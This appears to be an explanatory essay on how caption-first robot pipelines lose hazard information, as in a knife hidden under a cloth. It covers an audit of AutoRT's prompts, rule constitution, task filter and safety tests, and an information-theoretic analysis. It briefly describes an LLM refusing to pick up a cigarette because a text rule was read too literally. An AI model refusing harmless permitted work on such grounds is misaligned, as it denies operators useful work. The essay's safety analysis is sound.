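# Information lost when robots propose tasks from captions instead of images

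## How robots propose their own tasks from a scene

Some robots choose their own practice tasks. A camera photographs whatever is in front of the robot, an AI model suggests things the robot could do there, and the robot attempts one of them, usually so that engineers can use the recording as training data. For example, the robot might be at a kitchen counter that holds a sponge, a mug and a small knife. A cloth covers half of the knife, leaving only the handle visible.

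One way to build this robot is with a caption-first pipeline. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, describes the photograph in a caption, such as "a kitchen counter with a sponge, a white mug and a gray cloth." A language model (LLM), which here always means a model with text input only, then proposes tasks from the caption. "Pick up the cloth" and "wipe the counter with the cloth" are both reasonable proposals given that caption. But the caption doesn't mention the blade on the counter, and either task could drag it across the counter or off the edge.

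The alternative is an image-seeing proposer, also called end-to-end, in which one multimodal model receives the photograph and proposes tasks directly. Its input includes the knife handle, although the model may still overlook the handle, or identify the knife and propose a task involving the cloth anyway. The LLM in the caption-first pipeline had no information about the handle because of an omission, which occurs when a caption leaves out something visible in the image that affects which tasks are safe.

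### Why robots choose their own tasks

Models that control robots learn from recordings of robots handling things, and the web has no large collection of these. People usually make them by teleoperation, steering the arm through each task. *RoboGene* (2026) calls the physical costs of collecting robot data prohibitive, and *InSight* (2026) points to the human effort of demonstrating each new task. Because of the same expense, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues let robots gather data on their own in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024). Letting robots propose their own tasks also allows one person to supervise more of them. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues report in *AutoRT* (2024) that one person could watch three to five mobile robots running AutoRT, a caption-first system from Google DeepMind.

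Having robots propose their own tasks saves labor and can also make the training data more varied. A fleet that works through a short list of human-written tasks produces many recordings of the same few motions, and a model trained on them learns little else. *RoboGene* argues that data are useful when they widen the range of objects, scenes and skills, and describes choosing good task proposals automatically as an under-explored problem.

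*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem of choosing what to practice next from the better-studied problem of improving at a task someone has already specified. In its system, FIND, nobody tidies the table between attempts. A VLM examines the workspace as the last attempt left it and identifies which tasks from a fixed library are now possible. FIND then favors the tasks the robot has been failing. Each possible task gets a weight of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at that task, with a small minimum so that no task's chance falls to zero. The chance of selecting a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all the possible tasks. If only two tasks are possible, with success rates of 90% and 40%, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot practices the second task about six times in seven.

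Across eight real tasks, the success rate as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to step in 30 times, or roughly once every twelve minutes. This is much less work than steering every attempt by hand, but someone still had to attend to the robot.

FIND selects from a library of instructions that people wrote in advance. Fang and colleagues chose this approach to keep the instructions within what their control model could carry out. A fixed library also limits surprises, although a familiar task such as putting a cube in a bowl can become unsafe if something else is in the bowl. Systems that aim for variety let the model write new instructions for whatever it finds, which allows more kinds of mistakes.

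### From the camera to the arm

No later component can recover visual details that the camera misses. If the mug completely hides the knife, neither design can detect the knife.

In a caption-first pipeline, the VLM next turns the image into a caption, which may be sentences, a list of objects or both. The caption then goes to the task proposer, the model that suggests what the robot should attempt. Engineers usually add standing instructions to the proposer's prompt, such as a description of the robot, limits on what it can lift and rules about what to leave alone. A proposer that works directly from images can receive the same instructions, with the photograph in place of the caption.

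A task filter often follows the proposer and accepts or rejects the proposed tasks. *InSight* gives one reason for it, which is that the tasks a VLM proposes may not be feasible on the real robot. The filter can be another prompted model or a simple check on reach and force. Whether the filter receives the image is important to anyone auditing the system, because a filter that works from the caption alone has no more information about the knife than the proposer had.

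The policy, the control model that moves the arm, comes last. The most common modern type is the vision-language-action model, which takes a written instruction and a camera image and outputs numbers for the gripper's position and rotation (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, by training an existing vision-capable model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

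Such a policy brings the image back at the end of a caption-first pipeline, so the knife handle is in its input while the arm reaches for the cloth. But the policy's job is to carry out the instruction, and engineers do not normally train it to judge whether the instruction was a good idea. The VLM and the policy both receive the image, but a separate component selects the task, and it works from text.

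### Socratic Models and the caption as connector

This arrangement looks odd today, and the reasons for it are partly historical. It took its general form in *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Google proposed joining separately trained models through language, with no further training. They described a system as a graph in which each node is a module, either a large pretrained model or an outside service such as web search, and each edge carries text from one module to another. Their argument was that the models had learned different things. VLMs had learned from captioned images on the internet, and LLMs from a much wider range of text that included spreadsheets, exam questions and code. A VLM could connect words to pictures, an LLM could reason and plan, and both could handle text.

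A fill-in-the-blanks prompt connected the models. To caption a photograph, the system used a VLM to score the image against long lists of place and object names, then inserted the best matches into a template ("I think there might be a ..."). An LLM completed the template in several ways, and the VLM ranked the completions against the image. On 100 photographs from a standard captioning dataset, the system scored 44.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The best earlier method with no training for the task scored 18.0, and a system trained on the dataset scored 152.4.

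A second experiment is more revealing about text as a connector. The system wrote captions for pictures in articles, with the article text as additional input, and scored 38.9. When Zeng and colleagues also supplied the dataset's own description of each picture, the score rose to 93.8. Some of that gain may come from wording that the descriptions and captions share, but the result suggests that the LLM could write much better captions if the VLM gave it better text. Removing the visual information entirely raised the score slightly, from 38.9 to 40.1. The LLM could write a plausible caption from the article alone. (On a related task, writing literal descriptions of the pictures, removing the visual information lowered the score from 22.6 to 20.6.) Similarly, an LLM can propose sensible kitchen tasks from the word "kitchen" alone, so sensible proposals are weak evidence that information about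 the scene reached the LLM.

The paper's robot demonstration already resembles a caption-first pipeline. An object detector listed the objects on a simulated table, the list went into an LLM's prompt, the LLM wrote steps such as placing the red block on the blue block, and a policy executed them with a simulated arm. The objects were blocks and bowls. A name and a color cover nearly everything that matters about a block, so the demonstration was an easy test of text descriptions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that their captioning system often failed to capture attributes and spatial relations, and they listed passing images between modules as possible future work.

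Researchers in 2022 also had little choice about using captions. Hu, Hua and colleagues (2022) point out in *PromptCap* that many of the strongest language models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, were available only through a remote interface that accepted text. Outside researchers could not attach a vision component to the inside of such a model, so they converted the image to words. A stronger language model with a good caption could still outperform a weaker one with the image. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, GPT-3 with PromptCap captions answered 60.4% correctly, while Flamingo, which fed image features directly into a somewhat smaller language model, reached 57.8%.

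Connecting the models through text also let engineers swap either one for a newer model, and it avoided retraining a model with more than 100 billion parameters, which was expensive and could damage its general abilities. The text also helps with auditing, because an engineer who wants to know why the robot reached for the cloth can look up the exact sentence that the proposer received. A proposer that sees images does not offer this record in the same form.

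### When reasoning models began to take images

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave a language model visual input without first converting the image into a caption. They judged text alone to be insufficient for many tasks in which the geometry of the scene matters. Their model uses an encoder to turn an image into a series of vectors the same size as those that represent words. It places these among the words of the prompt, and the language model processes both together. In one published example, the model receives a photograph and a question about what steps a robot should take to be useful there. It answers with a list: clean the table, pick up trash, pick up the chairs, wipe them, put them down. This shows the model proposing tasks from an image, but a single example doesn't show how often the proposals would be safe.

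The change was gradual. Driess and colleagues also found that ordinary VLMs of the time could not directly solve robotic reasoning problems, and AutoRT, which appeared a year later, still used a caption as an intermediate step. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's history since 2018 as a gradual, overlapping shift from modular designs toward integrated general-purpose agents. Current task proposers are often integrated. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), for example, a VLM writes tasks directly from the camera image.

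By late 2026, the strongest general-purpose models can control robots as well as suggest tasks for them. Williams reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can specify gripper positions, although it pauses for seconds between movements. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled a simulated humanoid with a head camera and succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Captions were originally used because the best reasoning model could not take images, which is no longer true.

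Some reasoners, especially small ones, still cannot take images and depend on text instead. In the text-communication setup of *Latent-Lens* (2026), a small language model has to answer questions about a picture using only a vision model's response to it. Other designs combine images and text. The task-proposal prompt in *GUILD* (2026) includes six video frames of the task that the robot should eventually perform, but it describes the training scenes only as lists of objects to pick up and places to put them. Such a list can be complete for a simulated scene, since the simulator holds a record of every object, but a list that a VLM compiles from a photograph may be incomplete. An auditor who hears that a proposer is "multimodal" should therefore ask which images it receives and what they show.

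### Proposing a task and planning one

Much of the evidence about captions and robots concerns planning, in which a person supplies the task and the model works out the steps. SayCan, which Google released in 2022, is typical. Given a spill to clean, its LLM would produce steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill. The *Socratic Models* robot also followed human instructions, and every task in Artificial Analysis's humanoid tests has a stated goal. Ahn and colleagues contrast this kind of planning with their own work, in which the system generates the instructions itself.

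The difference is large for captions, because a known task indicates what to describe. Hu and colleagues' PromptCap therefore gives the captioning model the question before it writes the caption. In one example, the ordinary caption of a photograph is "A traffic light on a pole on a city street," which is accurate but doesn't help answer what food the restaurant on the sign serves. When the model is given that question, its caption mentions McDonald's. Compared with a generic captioner of the same architecture and training data, PromptCap raised accuracy by 3.8% on OK-VQA and by 9.2% on VQAv2, a broader set of questions about images.

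*D&A* (2026), a method for scoring videos of robots, separates description from judgment, and its prompt names the objects whose state the vision-language model must report in each frame. One pipeline in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) requires a caption that covers the relevant objects, then gives the model the original input again when it writes the formal planning problem, so details the caption missed are still available.

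A caption-first task proposer has neither form of help. The VLM describes the counter before any task exists, so there is no definite way to decide which details are relevant. The knife handle matters a great deal if the robot is going to lift the cloth, but hardly at all if it is going to move a mug at the other end of the counter. The VLM would have to anticipate every task that the LLM might later suggest, yet the LLM can suggest tasks only for objects in the caption. Once the LLM has proposed "pick up the cloth", the system should check what is under or beside the cloth, but it can check the image only if the designers send the photograph forward or query the VLM a second time.

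## Tracing what each component receives: the AutoRT system

System diagrams rarely show whether a component receives the photograph or only words about it. An arrow marked "scene" may represent an image, a paragraph or five nouns. The first step in auditing a robot that proposes its own tasks is therefore to copy the exact input of every component from the prompt templates and the code. The auditor then marks which parts of each input change with the scene and which are fixed text.

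With this inventory, the auditor can follow a single hazard through the system. For the knife under the cloth, the auditor checks whether removing the knife would change each component's input. If the input would stay the same, the component cannot respond to the knife, however capable the model is or carefully written its instructions are.

AutoRT is a convenient system to practice on because Ahn and colleagues printed its prompts in an appendix. They published it in January 2024, though, so the design is now old. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later Google DeepMind system that uses a multimodal model for high-level reasoning.

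### How AutoRT collected an episode

AutoRT ran for seven months in four office buildings, on 53 robots. The mobile ones had a single arm on a wheeled base and a camera on the head. At the start of each cycle, the robot chose a destination from a map of objects that a VLM had detected in the building. The choice was random but favored places whose objects resembled a fixed list of familiar things such as apples, bowls and sponges. The robot drove there and took a photograph, and a VLM wrote a description of the scene and named five objects in it. An LLM proposed tasks from this text. A second LLM prompt, the task filter, accepted or rejected each task, and the system picked one of the accepted tasks at random. After the robot attempted it, AutoRT scored how much the recording differed from earlier data.

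AutoRT had three policies for carrying out a task: teleoperation, scripted picking (a short program that picks up a named object), and the vision-language-action model RT-2. It chose the policy before proposing tasks, and each policy had its own prompt for proposing them. The three prompts did not contain the same information about the scene.

### The prompts, field by field

Much of the text in each prompt is a set of rules that Ahn and colleagues call the robot constitution. Three general rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, beginning with a ban on injuring people. Rule S1 forbids tasks involving humans, animals or other living things, S2 forbids interacting with sharp objects, "such as a knife", and S3 does the same for electrical objects. Two more rules cover the robot's limits, forbidding it to lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms.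 None of the rules mentions heat, so even if a caption named a hot pan, the LLM would have to infer that the general rule about injury applies.

The rules are the same in every scene. The table separates them from the input that varies.

| Component | Input that depends on the scene | Fixed input | Receives the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning VLM | Camera image | Prompt not printed | Yes |
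| Proposer, teleoperation | Five descriptions of the room and a subset of its objects | Rules; a request for ten complex, dexterous tasks | No |
| Proposer, RT-2 | Five descriptions of the room and a subset of its objects | Rules; a list of permitted task forms, such as "move x near y" | No |
| Proposer, scripted picking | A subset of the room's objects | Rules; a request for three picking tasks | No |
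| Task filter | The proposed tasks | Rules; a summary of the three policies; 14 worked examples | No |
| Scripted picking program | The name and position of one object | The program | Only to locate that object |
| RT-2 | Camera image and the chosen task | None | Yes |

The prompts introduce the object list as "a subset of objects in the room", so the LLM has some indication that the list is incomplete. However, it cannot find out what is missing, and the prompts don't include an instruction to be cautious about missing objects. Five descriptions may cover more of the scene than one would, although a model that overlooks a knife handle once may overlook it all five times. The appendix does not include the VLM's prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the engineers asked it to look for hazards. Anyone auditing a working system like this should obtain that prompt early.

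The most surprising entry is for the task filter, whose printed prompt template has only one blank, for the proposed tasks. The template contains no photograph, room description or object list. Yet the paper's introduction describes filtering as a decision "based on these observations and prompt", which suggests that the filter has some information about the scene. An auditor who relied on the introduction would have assumed that the filter receives information its template does not contain, although the code that ran on the robots may have differed from the printed prompt.

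### Where the rule against sharp objects can apply

When the kitchen caption omits the knife, the proposer's prompt still includes rule S2, but the text mentions nothing sharp, so the LLM proposes "pick cloth". The filter then receives "pick cloth" and the same rule. One of its worked examples accepts "Pick up tea bag", and a cloth seems just as harmless, so the filter accepts the task. The robot lifts the cloth off the knife even though both LLM steps followed the rule.

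Now suppose the caption is better and mentions a knife handle under a gray cloth. The proposer then has enough information to leave the cloth alone. If it proposes "pick cloth" anyway, the filter cannot catch the mistake, because it can enforce rule S2 only when the task itself names something sharp. AutoRT therefore loses information about the scene twice, once when the VLM turns the image into a caption and again when the proposer turns the caption into a task. Improving the caption would fix only the first loss.

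The same applies to living things. Ahn and colleagues' project page shows a person demonstrating one of AutoRT's proposals, "fluff the pillows on the couch". The task is sensible for most couches, but rule S1 would forbid it if a cat were asleep behind a pillow. The filter would receive the same six words either way.

Rules that operate on words can also be too strict. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind*, Gopalakrishnan recalls a rule against interacting with anything harmful. When a scene included a cigarette, the LLM declined to pick it up because cigarettes are harmful. The word "cigarette" was enough to trigger the rule, although a robot can pick one up without hurting anyone.

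AutoRT has some protection against captions that name an object that isn't there, because the scripted picking program searches for the named object and ends the episode if it can't find it. No similar check catches an object the VLM leaves out of the caption, since no component looks for it.

### Most episodes started from a list of objects

Scripted picking supplied 73,293 of AutoRT's 77,289 episodes (about 95%), teleoperation supplied 3,060, and RT-2 supplied 936. The proposal prompt for scripted picking also contains the least information, because it includes only the object list and omits the room descriptions.

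In Ahn and colleagues' example, the VLM lists soap, napkin, snack, cloth and sponge. If the counter held a dozen things, this five-item list would leave out at least seven. The list also omits positions and relations, so a cloth draped over a knife and a cloth hanging from a hook would both appear as "cloth". If the VLM also listed the knife, the LLM would receive the word "knife" but nothing to indicate that it should avoid the cloth.

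The picking program does not make up for this. According to the published pseudocode, it takes the object's name, finds the object's position, lowers the gripper, closes it and lifts by 25 centimeters. It stops if it cannot find the object, and it has a rule for when the arm gets stuck, but it does not check what is beside or under the object. It uses the camera to locate the object that the LLM has already chosen. RT-2 was the only one of the two automatic policies that worked from both the image and the instruction, and it carried out about 1% of the episodes.

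The arm also often failed to do the task that the filter had approved. Scripted picks succeeded 21% of the time, and RT-2 succeeded 4.7% of the time. Many of the failures were probably harmless, such as a gripper closing on air. But an arm that misses the sponge may push whatever is next to it, and the task description that the filter approved mentioned only the sponge.

### What the safety tests measured

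In the first of two tests of the proposer and the filter, Ahn and colleagues labeled all 259 tasks that AutoRT generated for 64 scenes. They judged 228 acceptable and 31 unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%) and passed the other 14. It also rejected 28 of the acceptable tasks. Filtering raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88% to 93%.

All 14 of the missed tasks came from the teleoperation prompt, which asks for creative and complex motions, and the teleoperators refused to perform them. This counts in AutoRT's favor because simple picking tasks are less likely to go wrong and a person reviewed the riskier proposals. But "unsuitable" covered impossible tasks as well as dangerous ones. A harmless task that needs two hands counts the same as one that involves a knife, so the 31 unsuitable tasks were not necessarily all dangerous.

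For the second test, the team arranged five scenes around things the robot should leave alone, including sharp items, lifelike toy animals and people. One version of the proposer's prompt included the constitution, one left it out, and a third encouraged bad behavior with examples such as "pick pen and poke person". The team ran each version with no filter, with a filter whose prompt left out the constitution, and with a filter whose prompt included it. The table gives the number of safe and feasible tasks out of those that remained after any filtering.

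| Filter | Proposer encouraged to be unsafe | Proposer without the rules | Proposer with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without the rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| With the rules | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The constitution clearly increased the share of safe tasks. With no filter, adding it to the proposer's prompt raised the share from 18% to 70%, and adding a filter that also contained it raised the share to 83%. These results may understate the benefit of the rules in the filter, since the filter prompt meant to lack them kept its worked examples, including one that rejects "Pick person" because it "violates rule F1, cannot harm a person". But five scenes is a small sample, and tasks from the same scene resemble one another.

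The paper also reports how many of the unsafe tasks each filter caught. With the rules in its prompt, the filter caught 34 of 36 when the proposer was encouraged to be unsafe and 35 of 41 when the proposer had no rules. When both prompts included the rules, as they did in AutoRT, the printed figure is 26 of 39. This must be an error, because the proposer with the rules produced only 15 unsafe tasks. The counts in the table imply that the filter caught ten of them and passed five. If so, the filter caught a smaller share of unsafe tasks when the proposer had also been given the rules. One plausible reason is that the proposer had already avoided tasks whose wording plainly broke a rule, leaving those that were harder to recognize. However, 15 tasks are only enough to suggest this.

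Neither test separates caption omissions from LLM errors. The LLM might propose an unsuitable task because the caption left out a hazard, or it might propose the task even though the caption mentioned the hazard. Distinguishing these cases would require listing the hazards visible in each photograph and counting how many the caption mentioned, which the paper does not report. The paper does contain signs of LLM error, such as a proposal to unplug a cable despite rule S3, but it does not show how common each kind of failure was.

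The second test mainly shows how an LLM handles hazards that are named in the text. The paper prints a set of tasks for only one adversarial scene, and all ten tasks mention scissors, a fire extinguisher or a table. The VLM had evidently named these objects, since the scissors and the fire extinguisher do not appear in the prompt's own examples. The filter with the rules rejected nine of the ten tasks. It could do so from the words alone, because "use the scissors to cut a piece of paper" breaks rule S2 in any room. The experiment also varied only the instructions to the LLMs, not the captions.

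An omission by the VLM could even have improved the score. If the VLM failed to mention a toy animal, the LLM would be less likely to propose a task that named it, and a person judging the tasks by their wording would mark them safe. The paper does not say whether the people who labeled the tasks could see the photographs.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper that shares two authors with AutoRT, addresses this problem directly. The team first had models generate images and instructions, but found that people could often judge an instruction without the image. For example, "Grab the chainsaw and swing it around" is a bad idea in nearly any scene. They therefore collected a second set by hand, with 59 images and 159 instructions whose answers depend on the image, such as "Place finger under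 this". A text-only filter could do well on these only by luck, so a set like this would test the part of AutoRT that its own adversarial scenes did not.

AutoRT's developers compared two captioning models, PaLI and FlexCap. They captioned 70 scenes with each, kept the LLM prompts the same and measured how varied the resulting tasks were, using the average distance between numerical representations of their wording. FlexCap scored 1.137 and PaLI 1.100, and FlexCap's object descriptions were more detailed, especially about color. Because the score measures the variety of tasks, a caption could score well and still leave out every sharp object in the room.

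Ahn and colleagues write in their list of limitations that the link between scene description and language model "can introduce an information bottleneck". The failures they name are invented objects, unfamiliar environments and motion blur. They do not mention correct but incomplete captions of sharp photographs, which could cause the same problem.

### Safeguards that did not depend on the caption

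Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), which announced AutoRT, acknowledges that careful prompting and self-critique cannot guarantee safety and describes several physical safety measures. These worked whether or not the VLM had noticed a hazard, but not all of them would have helped with the knife.

The most relevant safeguard was that staff removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle before it took any photographs. They would have removed the knife from the counter if they had noticed it. Staff also scattered items from a collection of more than 100, such as plastic toys and soda cans, around the buildings and swapped them every day to vary the tasks. This preparation limits what AutoRT's record can show about captions. Google DeepMind says the system safely ran as many as 20 robots at once, but people had arranged many of the scenes and cleared them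 of known dangers, and a home kitchen would not have been prepared in the same way.

People also watched the robots. Unless the workspace was barricaded, each robot had to be in sight of at least one person with a physical switch to stop it. A supervisor could have spotted the knife handle that the caption omitted. But each supervisor watched several robots, as many as eight if they were stationary, and might have been looking at another one when the arm reached for the cloth. Gopalakrishnan tells The Cognitive Revolution that the team turned to written rules partly because it could not add supervisors as fast as robots. Those rules apply only to text, so they are a poor substitute for a supervisor when the caption omits something visible on the counter.

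Each robot also paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and Gopalakrishnan mentions speed limits and collision avoidance. These measures help when an arm runs into a table or a person, but sliding a small knife across a counter takes very little force, so the arm would probably have kept moving.

Finally, a teleoperator checked each task before demonstrating it. This was the closest AutoRT came to a filter with access to the scene, since the teleoperator could compare the task with what was on the counter. Teleoperators caught all 14 unsuitable tasks that the LLM filter missed in the first test. But teleoperation supplied only 4% of the episodes. In the other 96%, no person routinely checked the task against the scene before the arm moved.

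### The same trace on later systems

In the rule check that Sermanet and colleagues use, the prompt instead contains the constitution, a description of the situation, the instruction and the image, and the model outputs whether the instruction violates the rules. If "pick cloth" went through this check, the input would also include the knife handle. They call AutoRT's constitution limited because people wrote it by hand and could not anticipate every rare danger, and much of their paper is about generating better rules from data. But they also explain that rules are not enough without the image. If someone tells a robot to deliver the cake it is carrying on its back, and the package is really a bomb, the text alone gives no reason to reject the instruction.

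Some systems still pass only text to the planner. In *RADAR* (2026), a system that generates robot training data, a VLM first identifies the objects in the scene and their shapes, such as an oval lemon. The planner receives this description without the raw image because, according to the paper, the image may cause it to hallucinate. Shape helps the robot choose a grip, but an auditor would also check whether the description can include an object's temperature or what lies underneath it.

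Even when the proposer receives the image, the safety check that follows can be narrow. In PlayWorld, for example, the robot can work for up to eight hours without supervision. Its safety filter, as Yin and colleagues call it, limits how far each joint can move and uses the VLM to detect objects drifting out of the arm's reach so that the robot can bring them back. Neither part compares the proposed task with the hazards on the table. PlayWorld's proposer does receive the image showing the knife handle, but if the VLM overlooks the handle while writing the task, the filter has no rule about knives to apply.

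## What the task proposer cannot recover from a caption

A text-only proposer has to treat two photographs the same way if they produce the same caption. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a yellow Labrador and a brown one whose photographs have the same caption. Similarly, the proposer cannot distinguish a counter with a knife under the cloth from one without if the VLM describes both as "a kitchen counter with a sponge, a white mug and a gray cloth."

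As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of the kitchen scenes a robot photographs contain a knife, always with the handle visible. The VLM can recognize the knife in 80% of those scenes, and when it can, it names the knife in the caption 75% of the time. It never mentions a knife that isn't there. The mention rate, which is the share of visible hazards that the caption names, is then 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. In 10,000 scenes there are 500 knives, and the captions mention 300 of them. Of the 200 omitted knives, the VLM failed to recognize 100 and recognized the other 100 but left them out.

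Failures of the latter kind occur in current models. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list every shape in crowded synthetic images and to state how many there were of each type. GPT-6.1's list was exactly right for 20 of 50 images, but for 19 of those 20 it stated wrong totals in the same response, even though it had the correct information.

### The data processing inequality

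Let X be the image, C the caption and T the proposed task. A caption-first pipeline is a chain, X → C → T, in which the image can affect the task only through the caption. This holds because the LLM receives only the caption and fixed instructions, and any randomness in its output is independent of the image. If the prompt contains other text that varies with the scene, such as a list from a separate object detector, that text counts as part of C.

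For any such chain, the data processing inequality states that

I(X;T) ≤ I(X;C).

Here I(X;C) is the mutual information between the image X and the caption C, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For every LLM and every prompt, the task cannot carry more information about the image than the caption does.

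The inequality also applies to a single fact about the scene, such as whether it contains a knife. Since 95% of scenes don't, the initial uncertainty is only 0.286 bits. An ideal reader of the photographs would remove all of it. The captions remove 0.146 bits, or about half, assuming nothing else in them hints at a knife. The tasks an LLM proposes from the captions alone therefore can't carry more than 0.146 bits of information about whether the scene contains a knife.

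Each additional processing step can lose more information about the image. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026) describes a chain in which one model writes a caption of about 180 words and another shortens it to 90 words, then 45, 20 and 8. Each version can contain no more information about the image than the previous one. A robot pipeline adds a similar step when it reduces a paragraph to five object names, or when its task filter receives only the proposed task.

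*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to a single VLM that describes an image and then reasons toward an answer. The paper presents this as an analogy, since the model still receives the image while it reasons. In a caption-first pipeline, the LLM never receives the image, so the inequality holds exactly.

### Omissions and other errors

An omission is only one way for the LLM to end up with the wrong idea of the counter.

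| Type of error | Example | What the LLM receives |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The caption leaves out the visible knife handle | No sign of a knife |
| Misnaming | The caption calls the knife a spoon | An object with the wrong dangers |
| Lost property | The caption calls a steaming mug "a mug" | The right object without its heat |
| Hallucination | The caption mentions a knife that isn't there | A danger that doesn't exist |
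| Hazard not captured | The cloth covers the whole knife, including the handle | No sign of a knife, and the photograph has none either |

A caption can name an object but omit a visible property, such as the steam rising from a mug. This loss is easy to overlook in an audit, since a count of named objects would treat the mug as a success. *RAVEN* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, gives the example of chicken thighs that a captioning model might describe only as meat in a refrigerator. The description is correct, but a later search for chicken thighs can fail because the caption doesn't specify the kind of meat. If the mug is hot but not steaming, an ordinary camera doesn't record the heat, so the image lacks that information too.

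Hallucination and omission need separate measurements because reducing one can increase the other. *PatchGate* (2026) notes that methods for suppressing hallucinations mainly adjust words the model was already likely to write, so they do little to recover objects it left out. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), a model trained with one such method, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the original model (93.4 words against 89.7) but named fewer types of object (2.2 against 3.2). If a robot is picking up cloths, a caption that mentions a nonexistent knife usually wastes an attempt, but one that omits a real knife can lead to an injury. A captioning model that hallucinates less may therefore be more dangerous if it also omits more.

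### What a caption without a knife implies

When the caption doesn't mention a knife, there may still be one. Of the 10,000 captions in the example, 9,700 don't mention a knife, and 200 of those describe scenes that contain one. The chance of a knife is therefore 200/9,700, or about 2%. In general, if *b* is the share of scenes with a knife and *m* is the mention rate, the chance that a knife is present when the caption doesn't mention one is

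*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)].

The caption has lowered the chance of a knife from 5% to 2%, which is useful but far from ruling one out. The result also depends on how common knives are. If 30% of scenes contained one, the same caption from the same VLM would leave an almost 15% chance of a knife. The LLM can't calculate this from the caption alone, because the caption includes neither the mention rate nor the share of scenes with knives.

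Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be. Suppose leaving a safe cloth alone does 1 unit of harm, the value of a lost attempt, and lifting a cloth off a knife does *c* units. If the chance of a knife is *p*, the expected harm is *pc* from lifting the cloth and 1 − *p* from leaving it. Lifting is better when *p* is below 1/(1 + *c*). Shi and colleagues use the same rule, which they credit to Elkan (2001), to decide when to delete doubtful objects from a model's report. Their threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss.

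| Cost of lifting the cloth off a knife (*c*) | Highest acceptable chance of a knife | Mention rate needed before lifting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | None, since 5% is already low enough |
| 40 | 2.4% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 98.1% |

The VLM's 60% mention rate is good enough if the harm is 40 times as bad as a lost attempt, but not if it is 100 times as bad. In the second case, the rate would need to be 81%, and it would reach only 80% even if the VLM named every knife it recognized. Better wording therefore can't make the captions good enough in that case unless the VLM also gets better at recognizing knives.

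### Why total information is the wrong target

The amount of information a caption carries about an image is a poor measure of its value for safety, because most of that information has no bearing on safety. Suppose mugs come in four equally common colors. A caption that gives the mug's color carries 2 bits about the image, about seven times the 0.286 bits carried by one that always states correctly whether there is a knife. Yet the mug's color doesn't help in deciding whether to lift the cloth.

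A better test is whether the caption leads to the same safe choices as the image. Let L(t, S) be the loss from doing task t in scene S. Given a caption, the best task is the one with the lowest average loss across all the scenes that the caption could describe. Averaging over captions gives the lowest expected loss that any proposer could achieve from text:

R(C) = E[ min over t of E[ L(t, S) | C ] ].

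R(X) is the same quantity with the image in place of the caption. The difference, R(C) − R(X), measures how much worse the task proposer does with the caption than with the image. It is zero when, for each caption, one task is best for every photograph that could have produced that caption. For a robot that only moves mugs at the far end of the counter, omitting a knife from the caption does not increase the difference.

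The difference can never be negative, according to a result by David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treats any observation that depends on an unknown state as an experiment. One experiment is more informative than another if it can achieve every expected loss that the other can, whatever the available actions and their losses. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives an equivalent condition that the worse experiment can be reproduced by randomly "garbling" the better one's outcome, as long as the garbling doesn't depend on the state in any other way. A VLM garbles in this sense because it turns a photograph into a caption without any other access to the counter. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain simply that the garbled version can't be better because someone with the original can always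 garble it and then make the same choice. A proposer with the photograph could therefore write the caption itself and choose whatever task the LLM would have chosen.

The knife example shows how far this measure can differ from bits. When the loss from harm is 40, a robot with no information about the scene should always leave the cloth, for an expected loss of 0.95 per scene. Captions reduce the expected loss to 0.80, and a perfect reading of the photographs would reduce it to zero. The captions provide about 16% of the possible benefit, even though they carry half the information about the knife. When the loss from harm is 10, they provide 60% of the benefit. When it is 100, they provide none, because the robot should leave the cloth whether or not the caption mentions a knife.

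A signal that carries more information can lead to worse decisions. Rauh and colleagues construct a case with three possible states, where responding correctly to either of two states earns a reward and the third state earns nothing. Calculated from their probabilities, one signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and another about 0.31 bits. Yet the best expected reward is 3/8 with the first signal and 1/2 with the second, because much of what the first reveals concerns the state that earns nothing. Neither signal is a garbled version of the other, so Blackwell's result doesn't rank them.

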